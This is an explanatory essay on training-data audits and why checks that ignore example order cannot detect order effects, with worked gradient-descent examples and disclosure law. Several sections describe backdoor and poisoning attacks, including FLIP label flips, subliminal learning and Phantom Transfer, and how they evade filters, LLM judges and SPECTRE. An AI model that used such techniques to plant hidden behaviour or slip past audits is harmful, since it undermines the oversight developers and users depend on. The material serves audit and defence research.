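# Auditing training data for effects of order: what content checks miss and what would have to be measured

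## How a training run uses its data, and what data audits check

A training-data audit examines the examples that developers use to train a machine-learning model. Auditors may check where the data came from, whether any of it is illegal, whether the labels are right, or whether somebody has inserted examples that will make the model misbehave later. Nearly all of these checks concern the contents of the data. But a neural network is trained through a long sequence of small updates, each starting where the last one ended, so the same examples in a different order can produce a different network. An *order effect* is a difference between two trained models that comes only from the order of their training examples. Whether an audit could detect one depends on what the audit examines and how the training run uses its data.

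### One short run

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large language models have billions of them, but one is enough to show how training works. Suppose the whole model is a single number, w, and the training examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8. The *loss* measures how far off the model is on an example. Here it is half the squared difference between w and the example, so when w is 0, the loss on the example 4 is 8.

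The *gradient* points in the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest, and its size is the steepness of the rise. For this loss, it is w minus the example. Each training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction, by the gradient times a *learning rate* that the developer picks, say 0.5. Developers usually average the gradients over a small group of examples, called a *batch*, for each step.

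Let the first batch be 2 and 4. With w at 0 the average gradient is −3, so w moves to 1.5. The second batch is 6 and 8, the average gradient is now −5.5, and w moves to 4.25. That completes one *epoch*, a single pass through the data. Before the next epoch the training program usually *shuffles* the examples into a new random order. If the new batches are 8 with 2 and then 4 with 6, w goes to 4.625 and then to about 4.81, closing in on 5, the value with the lowest average loss. (Had 6 and 8 come before 2 and 4 in the first epoch, w would have ended that epoch at 3.25 instead of 4.25.)

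The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into updates, and most optimizers carry information over from step to step. With momentum, a common choice, the optimizer keeps a running total in which old gradients fade by, say, a tenth at each step. The second update above would then use −5.5 plus nine tenths of −3, or −8.2, and w would land on 5.6. The first batch's gradient therefore contributes to both updates. AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, along with a step counter. These stored values are the *optimizer state*. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the parameters from some point in the run. Resuming exactly where the run left off also requires the optimizer state and the position in the shuffled data.

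Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained a small image classifier on 50,000 pictures for 200 epochs in batches of 256, or about 39,000 updates. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 75 and 125. The classifier was therefore trained on each picture 200 times, and for the last 75 the learning rate was a hundredth of its initial value.

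### The stages of a language model

Developers train language models in stages rather than on a single shuffled pool of data. Each stage has its own data, and each one after the first starts from the checkpoint that the previous stage produced.

*Pretraining* comes first and gives the model most of its knowledge. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes the usual task, which is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in long stretches of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Mid-training continues on more selective data. *Instruction tuning*, also known as supervised fine-tuning, follows and trains the model on demonstrations of good responses. Preference optimization uses pairs of outputs and makes the better one in each pair more likely. The *K2-Horizon* developers took their pairs from the model's own output, to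 stop small models from repeating themselves in loops, so these pairs could not have existed before the earlier stages were over. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the updates favour those that scored well.

The mixture can also shift within a stage. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and search, divides mid-training into three parts with progressively longer documents. From the first part to the last, the share of knowledge data rises from 10.50% to 14.23%, and the share of agentic data, which covers tool use and multi-step tasks, rises from 1.50% to 3.30%. Outsiders can rarely check such schedules. *Olmo 3* (2025) is an exception because its developers released the actual data mixes for base-model training, including 6 trillion tokens for pretraining, and all intermediate checkpoints.

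Developers choose the order of training stages deliberately. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on short texts damages a model's ability to find information in long ones, which an earlier stage had built up. The developers therefore added a round of fine-tuning on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens. For the smaller of their two models, a batch held 32 sequences, so a single update could cover more than eight million tokens. They then compared the resulting checkpoints and used the best one for reinforcement learning. This is practical evidence that later data can undo the effects of earlier data, but it is weaker than a controlled comparison, which would need the same examples in two different orders.

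### What auditors check

The checks in common use differ in what they take in and what they give back.

| Check | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Source and licence records | Names, origins and terms of use of the datasets | An inventory, with gaps and conflicts |
| Content filters | One document, image or recording | Keep or drop, or a score for quality or safety |
| Duplicate removal | The whole collection | Groups of identical or nearly identical items, and a collection without the extras |
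| Label-error detection | Examples, their labels, and a model's features or predictions | A suspicion score for each label |
| Statistical search for planted examples | A trained model's internal representations of the examples | A suspicion score for each example |
| Loss and gradient monitoring | The current batch and the current model | A few numbers per step, with an alarm at a spike |

Content filters and label checks are *per-example audits* because they judge each item by its own content, label or score. Source records and duplicate removal are *dataset-level audits*, which examine the collection as a whole. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists quality filtering, safety filtering and duplicate removal. The company says it may also use keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching against illegal material. Hash-matching compares a file's digital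 fingerprint with those of known files.

Label-error detection looks for examples whose labels disagree with a model's predictions or with similar examples. Confident Learning, the standard method, finds examples where a model's predicted probabilities favour a class other than the labelled one. A nearest-neighbour check counts how many of the most similar examples carry a different label. A prototype check flags an example if it is closer to the average of another class than to that of its own. A loss filter, which needs the least compute, ranks examples by the trained model's loss, on the assumption that wrong labels are harder to fit.

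Methods for finding planted examples look for unexpected structure within a class. Spectral signatures finds the direction along which a class's representations vary most and flags the examples far out along it. Activation clustering splits each class into two clusters and looks for a suspicious minority. SPECTRE refines the spectral approach with estimates of a class's normal spread that a few bad examples cannot easily distort. All three need a model already trained on the suspect data.

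During the run, engineers monitor the loss and the size of the gradient. These are *batch statistics*, which are computed within one batch, and a spike in either usually leads engineers to look for corrupted data or too high a learning rate. This check still uses only one batch at a time, and none of the six checks takes the sequence of examples as an input.

### How well a label audit works

In a study from October 2026, Dey and Islam tested several of these methods on a hard case, an attack called FLIP that installs a backdoor by changing only labels. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker. In FLIP, the attacker trains models on a conventionally backdoored dataset and records how their parameters change during training, then searches for labels on the clean pictures that would move a new model's parameters along the same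 path.

Dey and Islam used 1,500 wrong labels out of 50,000 to make a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, respond to a faint wave pattern. When they laid the pattern over test pictures of trucks, the network classified 99.7% of them as deer. It still classified 89.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 92.6% for a network trained on clean labels. No training picture contains the pattern, so an auditor would find no altered images.

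In one test, the detectors stayed the same and only the features they read changed. Detection was scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For an attack that relabels dogs as cats, the nearest-neighbour check scored 0.546 on features from the network trained on the wrong labels. It scored 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never been given these labels. Features from a network of the same design trained on clean labels gave 0.995, so the design doesn't explain the low score. Training on the wrong labels had rearranged the features to fit those labels, and the check could barely tell them from correct ones.

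Detection is only half of an audit, so they also deleted the suspects and trained the classifier again:

| Attack | Defence | Pictures deleted | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 99.7% | 89.5% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 1.0% | 90.9% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype check on DINOv2 | 2,981 | 0.2% | 92.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 94.7% | 89.3% |
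| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 51.3% | 89.1% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype check on DINOv2 | 2,728 | 24.3% | 91.9% |

The remaining 24.3% slightly overstates the attack's effect, because a network trained on clean labels already mistakes 6.1% of those triggered dogs for cats. The loss filter did far worse. To catch 90% of the wrong labels in the dog-to-cat attack, it would have discarded 29,393 correctly labelled pictures, compared with 2,082 for the prototype check.

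A good detection score was a poor guide to how the final model behaved. On the dogs-and-cats data, Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the prototype check (0.959 to 0.951). But after the same number of deletions, the attack still worked 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the prototype check. AUROC measures the entire ranking, while an auditor deletes only the top-ranked examples. When the attacker knew about the prototype check and chose labels to evade it, the check found only 1.4% of those labels.

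These results all come from one dataset, one network design and one working trigger. DINOv2 also works well on such pictures. Its features classify CIFAR-10 with 96.3% accuracy using only nearest neighbours, so this study can't establish how well the audit would work on other images, such as medical scans.

The study barely deals with order. The nearest-neighbour score is so coarse that 396 pictures tied for most suspicious in the truck attack. The program ranked these pictures by their position in the dataset, which is unrelated to when the network trained on them. The main retraining results are averages over three random seeds. A seed usually sets both the starting parameters and the shuffling, so any order effect would be part of the reported spread (2.5 percentage points for the prototype check on dogs and cats), along with the effects of everything else that varies between runs.

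### What the law requires developers to disclose

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers every stage from pretraining to alignment and fine-tuning. Providers name large public datasets, describe their other sources, list the most important web domains they scraped, and explain how they removed illegal content. They report the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, the highest of which is anything above 10 trillion tokens. They do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources, and the Commission deliberately kept the precise details of how they curate data and train their models confidential.

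No field in the template covers the order in which data is used. The dates it records are collection dates, and the section on overall size describes the data "after pre-processing and before the training of the model". Readers can infer a rough order between releases, because a company that modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added and names the model it started from, so the added data must have come later. Providers can volunteer more information in the optional comment boxes.

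For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote "N/A" in the box for other information about data processing. Its summary does give the latest date of data collection as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model went on the EU market, so data collected that day can only have entered training near the end. Such summaries are often thin and sometimes missing. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from Trinity College Dublin, counts 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one but have none. It grades the Astra summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty to publish these summaries, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

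California's Assembly Bill 2013 comes slightly closer to addressing the order of training data. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets (full text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). xAI, the developer of Grok, is challenging the law in court. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the appeals court had published no decision by 28 November and that the requirement remained in force.

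Most of the law's twelve items concern sources, rights, personal information and processing. Item eleven covers the dates on which the datasets "were first used during the development" of the system. A developer who gave a date for each dataset would reveal a coarse order of first use, but nothing about repeated use or the sequence within a dataset. The wording does not clearly require separate dates. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives a single year, 2021, for the first use of all the company's datasets.

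## Why a check that ignores order cannot detect an effect of order

Suppose two training runs use the same examples in different orders, and one produces a safe model and the other an unsafe one. An audit that ignores order has the same input in both cases, so it returns the same verdict on both and is wrong about one of them.

The argument has three premises:

1. The check depends only on single examples, on the *multiset* (all the examples in the run, with the number of times each appears, but not their order), or on the batches without their sequence.
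2. Two training sequences agree on everything the check depends on.
3. Those two sequences produce models that differ in a way that matters.

If all three hold, more computing power or a cleverer algorithm won't help, because a calculation's output can't vary when its input doesn't. A randomized check might give two different answers, but it would be equally likely to flag either run. An auditor could be sure of catching the unsafe model by rejecting both, but that would mean rejecting the safe one too. A check of this kind is *order-blind*, meaning that rearranging the training sequence doesn't change its result.

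LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, argues that current audits of training data all have this limitation. In the runs LeDoux compares, every example is legitimate, the dataset as a whole never changes and, according to the paper, gradient statistics within a batch look normal. The first two points follow directly from the set-up, but the point about batches needs closer examination.

### Six examples in three batches

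In this example, the training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 6, labeled "low", and 8, 10 and 12, labeled "high". The model is again a single number, w, that starts at 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, each update moves w halfway to the average of the batch. Training doesn't use the labels, which are only there for an auditor to count. We call the model unsafe if w ends above 6.

| | Rising run | Falling run | Sorted run |
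|---|---|---|---|
| Batches, in order | (2, 8), (4, 10), (6, 12) | (6, 12), (4, 10), (2, 8) | (2, 4), (6, 8), (10, 12) |
| Low and high labels in each batch | 1 and 1, 1 and 1, 1 and 1 | 1 and 1, 1 and 1, 1 and 1 | 2 and 0, 1 and 1, 0 and 2 |
| Gradient at each step | −5, −4.5, −4.25 | −9, −2.5, +0.75 | −3, −5.5, −6.75 |
| Final value of w | 6.875 | 5.375 | 7.625 |

The rising and falling runs use the same three batches in opposite orders. Any statistic an auditor computes from a single batch, such as its label counts or its average, therefore takes the same three values in both runs. Yet the rising run ends with an unsafe model and the falling run with a safe one. This happens because later batches count for more in the final w, which is half the last batch's average plus a quarter of the middle batch's and an eighth of the first batch's.

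The sorted run contains the same six examples as the other two, so a check on the multiset gives the same result for all three. But its batches have different members, and an auditor who counts labels batch by batch will notice that one batch has only low labels and another has only high ones.

What a check can detect therefore depends on how much information it uses. Six examples can be ordered in 720 ways. If they are trained on in batches of two, the order within a batch makes no difference, because the update uses only the average, and that leaves 90 distinct training sequences. The table shows how many different inputs a check at each of five levels of information could receive from those 90 sequences.

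| Level | What the check uses | Different inputs | A check at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Each example on its own | 1 | Content filter |
| Multiset | All the examples, including repeats | 1 | Duplicate removal |
| Unsequenced batches | Which examples shared a batch | 15 | Label counts per batch |
| Sequenced batches | Which batch came at each step | 90 | Inspection of a data-order log |
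| Sequenced batches with model state | The same, plus the parameters and optimizer state at each step | 90 | Retraining from a checkpoint to compare results |

Label counts use only part of the information at their level. Of the 15 ways to group the examples into pairs, six put one low and one high number in every batch. The three batches in each of these groupings can be ordered in six ways, so 36 of the 90 sequences have identical label counts. The rising and falling runs are the two extremes of those 36.

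Recording the model's state along with the data order doesn't let an auditor distinguish any more sequences, but it shows how each batch changed the model. An auditor with the starting parameters, the training code and a full log of the data order could in principle recompute that state by rerunning the training.

LeDoux acknowledges treating the make-up of batches and their sequence as one thing, so the experiment doesn't isolate the purest case for the claim, in which whole batches change places and nothing else does. The task is arithmetic, with 9,973 possible answers, and one of the orders sorts the examples by answer. Each batch of 256 then spans only eight or nine answers, whereas a random batch would contain about 250, so an auditor could detect the sorting by counting the labels in each batch. Another order repeats one random shuffle in every epoch. The same 256 examples then share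 a batch each time, which would practically never happen with fresh shuffling, and an auditor could spot this from a list of batches without knowing their sequence.

A gradient depends on the model as well as the batch, so a gradient monitor is not strictly order-blind, and the argument from identical inputs doesn't cover it. For example, the gradient on the batch (2, 8) is −5 when that batch comes first and +0.75 when it comes last. The monitor may still miss the effect in practice. An alarm set for gradients larger than 10 would not go off in any of the three runs, and an engineer watching a single run has no second one to compare it with.

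### Hidden signals that do not depend on order

Content checks also miss effects that have nothing to do with order. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In the usual experiment, researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, and train another copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of them. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before training.

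Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, raised that rate from 9.5% to 39.0% in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The effect appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged, but vanished when they trained all the parameters. The rate also dropped to 2.6% when they asked about animals without the model's default system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation.

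This recipe doesn't specify a sequence. Nief and colleagues found that most of the variation between runs came from the random seed for generating the numbers, and little from the seed for training. A training seed usually controls the shuffling, among other things, so order probably matters little here. A direct test would vary only the shuffling.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activations in a particular direction. Gradients on the teacher's numbers have a small but consistent component that pushes the student in the same direction, and these pushes add up in more or less any order. When the researchers cancelled the student's shift after training, more than half of the trait disappeared.

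A better content check can find this kind of signal. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the system prompt that best predicts a dataset. They prove that, under idealised conditions, no other system prompt predicts the data as well as the one that generated them. Trying every prompt is impossible, so their method, SALVE, approximates the search. They put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt normally goes and tune them until the model predicts the data as well as possible. Then they prompt the model to describe those vectors in words, and build up a prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that predict the data best.

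SALVE recovered 20 prompts from number lists generated by teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of them named the right animal. None of the prompts found by seven other search methods did. SALVE needs the dataset and the original model but not the training order, so it would work equally well on a reshuffled copy. The signal it finds is in the multiset, meaning the examples and how often each appears, though weaker checks fail to extract it. Two runs that differ only in order have the same multiset, so no check of the multiset can tell them apart.

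Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe *Phantom Transfer*, an attack based on subliminal learning that is harder to catch. They started from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, and had a teacher model write short answers under a hidden system prompt instructing it to favour a target (Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom). They deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns connected with the target. They also gave GPT-5.1-mini a description of the attack, had it rate each remaining answer three times, and deleted any in which it found a trace of favour. The remaining answers looked like data for training a model to be brief. For instance, the teacher's answer to a request to explain what an API is was "A software intermediary."

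The researchers fine-tuned four models on these answers and asked each one in 50 ways to name its favourites. Models trained on control answers, which the teacher wrote without the hidden prompt, hardly ever named the target. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named it after training on answers from Gemma 3, a different company's model, with three treatments of the data. Removing answers at random is the baseline.

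| Target | 10% of answers removed at random | Answers removed by a judge that had details of the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Paraphrasing helped most, but it came close to stopping the attack only in the Stalin case. The word-frequency filters and judges flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers. SPECTRE did no better, although it had nearly eliminated the truck-to-deer attack in Dey and Islam's study. After SPECTRE filtering, GPT-4.1 Mini still named Reagan 82% of the time.

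Even so, the signal is in the content. The poisoned and control datasets contain different answers, so there is a difference that a content check could detect. The attacker chooses the text and doesn't need to control its order. Draganov and colleagues also found that the attack's strength depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, which is a property of the multiset. They trained a classifier to sort single answers into five groups, one clean and one for each target, and it was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That signal is weak, but a content check on reordered data would have none.

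Examples that look harmless individually can also reveal information when combined. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres from it. No single distance identifies the city, but the model worked out, though not reliably, that it was Paris, and could answer questions about its country and food. A per-example audit would find nothing wrong with these data, although an auditor could find the city using the whole collection and a map. The results are averages over ten fine-tuned models, each with its own data order, city names and wording, so they don't depend on one favourable order.

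### When the argument does not apply

A check that ignores order can't distinguish a safe run from an unsafe one with the same data, but it may still prevent the unsafe one, because some order effects depend on particular examples being in the data. In fine-tuning experiments from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 20 poisoned examples were enough for a successful attack at the start of training but not at the end. The difference comes from their position, but a filter that catches all 20 would prevent the attack without any information about order.

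*Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives stronger evidence that removing dangerous material from pretraining data can work. A model trained on the filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. If deliberate retraining has such trouble restoring it, merely reordering the filtered data seems even less likely to do so. But filtering depends on knowing what to remove. A filter that deletes every mention of Paris would leave in the distances to City 50337, and LeDoux's arithmetic data contains nothing harmful to delete.

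A dataset could also be safe in every order, in which case checks that ignore order would be enough. Proving this is much harder than checking the examples, because even twenty different batches have more than two billion billion possible orders, too many to try. If an auditor instead tests 300 random shuffles and every run turns out safe, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of shuffles are unsafe. That may be enough for a developer who shuffles at random, but it doesn't protect against someone who deliberately picks an unsafe order.

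A mathematical guarantee would cover those orders too, and one exists for some simple models. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, then long enough training with a suitably shrinking learning rate reaches that point whatever the order of the data. In the six-number example, w would settle at 7. That would be unsafe by the rule above, but every order would be equally unsafe, so a single test would reveal it. The losses of neural networks don't have this shape. Using the whole dataset in every update would also remove the effect of order, because there would be no batches to rearrange, but each update of a large language model would then require a pass through trillions of tokens.

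Finally, an auditor can test the finished model, whose parameters reflect any effect of the order. In the six-number example, this means reading off w. With a language model, it means asking questions, and the result depends heavily on which ones. Draganov and colleagues tried several such audits on models they had poisoned to favour Reagan. When they asked directly about the model's favourites, a judge model reported something abnormal in 100% of evaluations of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Petri, an automated framework in which one model questions another at length, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

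They also built a backdoored version that favours Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentions Reagan, and direct questioning worked much less well on it. None of these tests relies on knowing how the preference got into the model. They would work no better or worse if an unusual order of harmless examples had produced the preference. Either way, the auditor would have to ask about the right subject and happen to include the trigger.

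## Why the order of updates changes the model, and by how much

In the six-number example, rearranging the batches changed the final model because later batches counted for more. That model was a single number with a very simple loss, but order matters in any model whose gradients change as its parameters move. For two small steps, a formula gives the difference that order makes, which is very small for plain gradient descent and larger for the optimizers most developers use. Whether the effect matters depends on what it is compared with. Most of the evidence comes from runs with randomly shuffled data.

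### Two batches in either order

Let θ be the parameters, θ_0 their starting values, η the learning rate, and A and B two batches. Each batch has its own loss and so its own gradient at θ_0, g_A or g_B. Each also has a *Hessian*, H_A or H_B, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Multiplying the Hessian by a small change in the parameters gives approximately the resulting change in the gradient.

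Suppose the model trains on A first, which moves the parameters by −ηg_A. At the new position, B's gradient is no longer g_B but about g_B − ηH_B g_A. The extra piece is the *cross-term*, the part of B's gradient that comes from the update on A. Taking the second step with this gradient gives

θ_AB = θ_0 − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A + O(η³)

where O(η³) stands for leftover terms that shrink at least as fast as η³. With B first, the η² term becomes η²H_A g_B and the terms before it stay the same. Subtracting one result from the other leaves

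θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + O(η³)

The vector in parentheses is the *bracket*, known in mathematics as a Lie bracket. It measures how much the result of two movements depends on their order. Sweeney (2026) proves the formula in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* for losses whose Hessians don't change abruptly near the starting point, provided the learning rate is small enough for both steps to stay nearby.

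The formula can be checked with one parameter. Let A's loss be ½θ² and B's loss be 2(θ − 1)², and start from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. A's gradient is θ, which is 0 at the start, so a first step on A changes nothing. B's gradient is 4(θ − 1), which is still −4, so the second step takes θ to 0.40. In the opposite order, the step on B takes θ to 0.40, where A's gradient is 0.40, so the step on A brings θ back to 0.36. The second derivatives are 1 for A and 4 for B, so the bracket is 4 × 0 − 1 × (−4) = 4. Multiplying by η² gives 0.04, which matches the gap exactly because the losses are quadratic and their third derivatives are zero. The formula also accounts for the earlier run on 2, 4, 6 and 8, in which swapping the first two batches changed w from 4.25 to 3.25.

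The bracket is zero if both gradients are zero or if the two batches affect entirely separate parameters. Even a large bracket may have little effect on a particular behaviour, because a shift at right angles to a test loss's gradient hardly changes that loss. Sweeney estimates the change by multiplying the bracket by the test loss's gradient, and the sign of the product predicts which order gives the lower test loss.

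The terms in η cancel in this derivation because both steps use the same learning rate. If the rate changes from η₁ to η₂ between the steps, swapping the batches also moves the result by (η₁ − η₂)(g_B − g_A), even without curvature. In the example, a rate of 0.1 for the first step and 0.05 for the second gives 0.20 for A then B and 0.38 for B then A. The gap is more than four times as large as before and has the opposite sign, because B's large gradient now has more effect when it comes first. A learning-rate schedule therefore creates order effects of its own, especially between batches far apart in the run.

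### From two batches to a whole run

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, did the same expansion for a whole epoch of plain gradient descent. To first order, the epoch moves the parameters by −η times the sum of all the batch gradients at the starting point, which doesn't depend on the order of the batches. The second-order part has one term for every pair of batches, which is η²H_B g_A if A comes before B and η²H_A g_B otherwise.

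Averaged over all possible orders, each pair contributes half of each term. Any particular order adds or subtracts half of each pair's bracket, times η². A random order adds this amount for some pairs and subtracts it for others, so much of the effect cancels.

An order effect is a departure from the average over orders, and that average isn't zero. Smith and colleagues show that it acts like a penalty added to the loss, equal to η/4 times the mean squared size of the batch gradients. Training therefore tends to avoid places where individual batches still have large gradients, even if those gradients cancel in the total. This is *implicit regularization*, and when the researchers added the penalty to the loss explicitly, test accuracy improved at small learning rates. The implicit penalty comes from the finite size of each step and vanishes as the learning rate approaches zero.

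A developer can remove the second-order departure by running each epoch's batches again in reverse, so that every pair occurs in both orders. With a learning rate of 0.01 in the one-parameter example, the sequences A, B, A, B and B, A, B, A end 0.00078 apart, while the sequences with a reversed second pass, A, B, B, A and B, A, A, B, end 0.00002 apart.

All this assumes that the number of batches times the learning rate is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. Dey and Islam's image classifier had 196 batches per epoch and an initial learning rate of 0.1, so the product was nearly 20. At such values, the higher-order terms may matter as much as the ones in the formula.

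In *Randomised Splitting Methods and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Shaw and Whalley (2025) approach the forward-and-back order through numerical analysis. A *splitting method* solves a hard equation by handling its parts one after another, much as a shuffled epoch handles the parts of the total loss. For bowl-shaped losses, they compare bounds on the average squared distance between the final parameters and the lowest point. With a constant learning rate h, the bound is proportional to h if each batch is a fresh random draw and to h² if the program reshuffles the data every epoch. With momentum, the bound is proportional to h³ for reshuffling and h⁴ for the forward-and-back order.

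Part of the advantage of reshuffling over fresh draws does not come from order. Fresh draws use some examples twice and skip others, so two runs also differ in which examples they use and how often. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) deals with this difference too. In Sweeney's summary, it describes training on reshuffled data as training on fresh draws plus a regularizing term, again of second order.

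Near a minimum, late batches also affect the model more than early ones, because each update brings different starting points closer together, so the effects of earlier batches fade. *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (Dherin, Avelin and colleagues, 2025) shows this by comparing ordinary training with a backward version, which at any given step has applied the same batches in the opposite order, newest first. With a constant learning rate, ordinary training generally keeps moving around within a region, while the backward version converges to a point.

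The simplest example has only two possible updates, one that always sends the parameters to x and one that always sends them to y. In ordinary training the model is wherever the latest batch sent it, while in backward training it stays where the first batch sent it. Backward training is a proof of concept, because a straightforward program has to start again from the beginning at every step.

Over a long run, the total effect of order depends largely on whether the small differences it causes point the same way. If 10,000 equal pushes along a line each go in a random direction, the net displacement is typically about 100 pushes, because the typical distance covered by a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps. If they all go in the same direction, it is 10,000. Fresh shuffling comes close to the random case, but sorting the data or repeating one order in every epoch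 can make the differences accumulate in one direction.

Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, divides a run into short windows and proves that the gap between models trained in two different orders grows with the square root of the number of windows if each window is shuffled independently, and in proportion to the number of windows if the order has a consistent effect. The proof requires later training to damp earlier displacements quickly enough, and it covers only runs that are short relative to 1/η.

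When the losses are bowl-shaped, the gap between the two models can't keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. If the one-parameter model repeats A, B and its twin repeats B, A, both with a learning rate of 0.1, the gap is 0.04 after one round and about 0.062 after two. It levels off near 0.087 because the losses that push the models apart also pull both of them back towards the minimum.

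### Momentum and AdamW

In plain gradient descent, an update depends only on the current batch and the current parameters. Momentum and AdamW also use running averages from earlier steps, and Sweeney shows that this generally makes the order effect proportional to η instead of η².

Take the form of momentum in which the stored average m becomes βm + (1 − β)g at each step, where g is the new gradient, and the parameters then move by −ηm. With β at 0.9, a gradient contributes 0.1 of its size to the current update, 0.09 to the next, 0.081 to the one after that, and so on. In a window of K steps, the gradient from step r takes part in K − r + 1 updates. Its contributions add up to

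1 − β^(K−r+1)

Over 16 steps this weight falls from 0.815 for the first gradient to 0.100 for the last. AdamW has the same two values in Sweeney's main set-up, where the step counter has already reached 100. Lowering the learning rate shrinks every contribution, but the weights don't depend on it and stay just as uneven, so rearranging the gradients still changes the weighted sum.

The two losses from before show the difference. In this table the momentum average starts at zero and β is 0.9.

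| Optimizer | Learning rate | A then B | B then A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.4000 | 0.3600 | +0.0400 |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.01 | 0.0400 | 0.0396 | +0.0004 |
| Momentum | 0.1 | 0.0400 | 0.0756 | −0.0356 |
| Momentum | 0.01 | 0.0040 | 0.0076 | −0.0036 |

Dividing the learning rate by ten divides the gap by a hundred with plain gradient descent, but only by about ten with momentum. Momentum also changes the sign of the gap, because B's large gradient contributes to two updates if B comes first and only one if B comes second.

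Some of this gap is temporary. The part of a gradient that hasn't yet reached the parameters is still in the stored average and will enter later updates. If training continued at the same learning rate and the gradients barely changed, momentum would eventually give every gradient the same total weight. The gap remains if the run stops or the learning rate falls before the rest of the gradient has been applied. Sweeney therefore limits the result to a short window and notes that independent reshuffling can average out the effect over many windows.

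To test the theory, Sweeney fine-tuned Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on mathematics and code using LoRA. After a warm-up, Sweeney saved the parameters and the full optimizer state, then replayed the same set of 16-step orders from that state at several learning rates. The replays were deterministic to the last bit, so at a given learning rate only the order could make the results differ.

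The outcome of interest was how quickly the variance between orders falls as the learning rate η falls. Variance scales with the square of the effect, so on a log-log plot of variance against η, an effect proportional to η gives a slope of 2 and one proportional to η² gives a slope of 4.

| Optimizer | Variance slope | Fall in variance for a tenfold cut in learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.83 | about 68-fold |
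| Momentum | 2.00 | 100-fold |
| Plain gradient descent | 4.00 | 10,000-fold |

AdamW scales each parameter's steps by a running average of squared gradients, which also depends on order, but momentum alone is enough to produce the change. When Sweeney lengthened the momentum average in inverse proportion to the learning rate, the effect was again nearly proportional to η². In a broader test with a separate warm-up at each learning rate, the AdamW slope was only 1.20. The learning rate had also changed the state each measurement started from. Correcting for how much the batches differed in that state raised the slope to 1.86.

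Sweeney also derives the size of the noise. For a simplified AdamW whose scaling of each parameter stays fixed, the main part of the variance over random orders is

η² × K/(K − 1) × σ_φ² × V_K

Here σ_φ² measures how much the batches differ in their effect on the loss of interest. V_K is the sum of the squared differences between the position weights and their mean, which is 0.757 for the 16-step window and zero for plain gradient descent. Order noise therefore grows when batches are less alike, so a window that mixes mathematics with code should be noisier than one with only mathematics.

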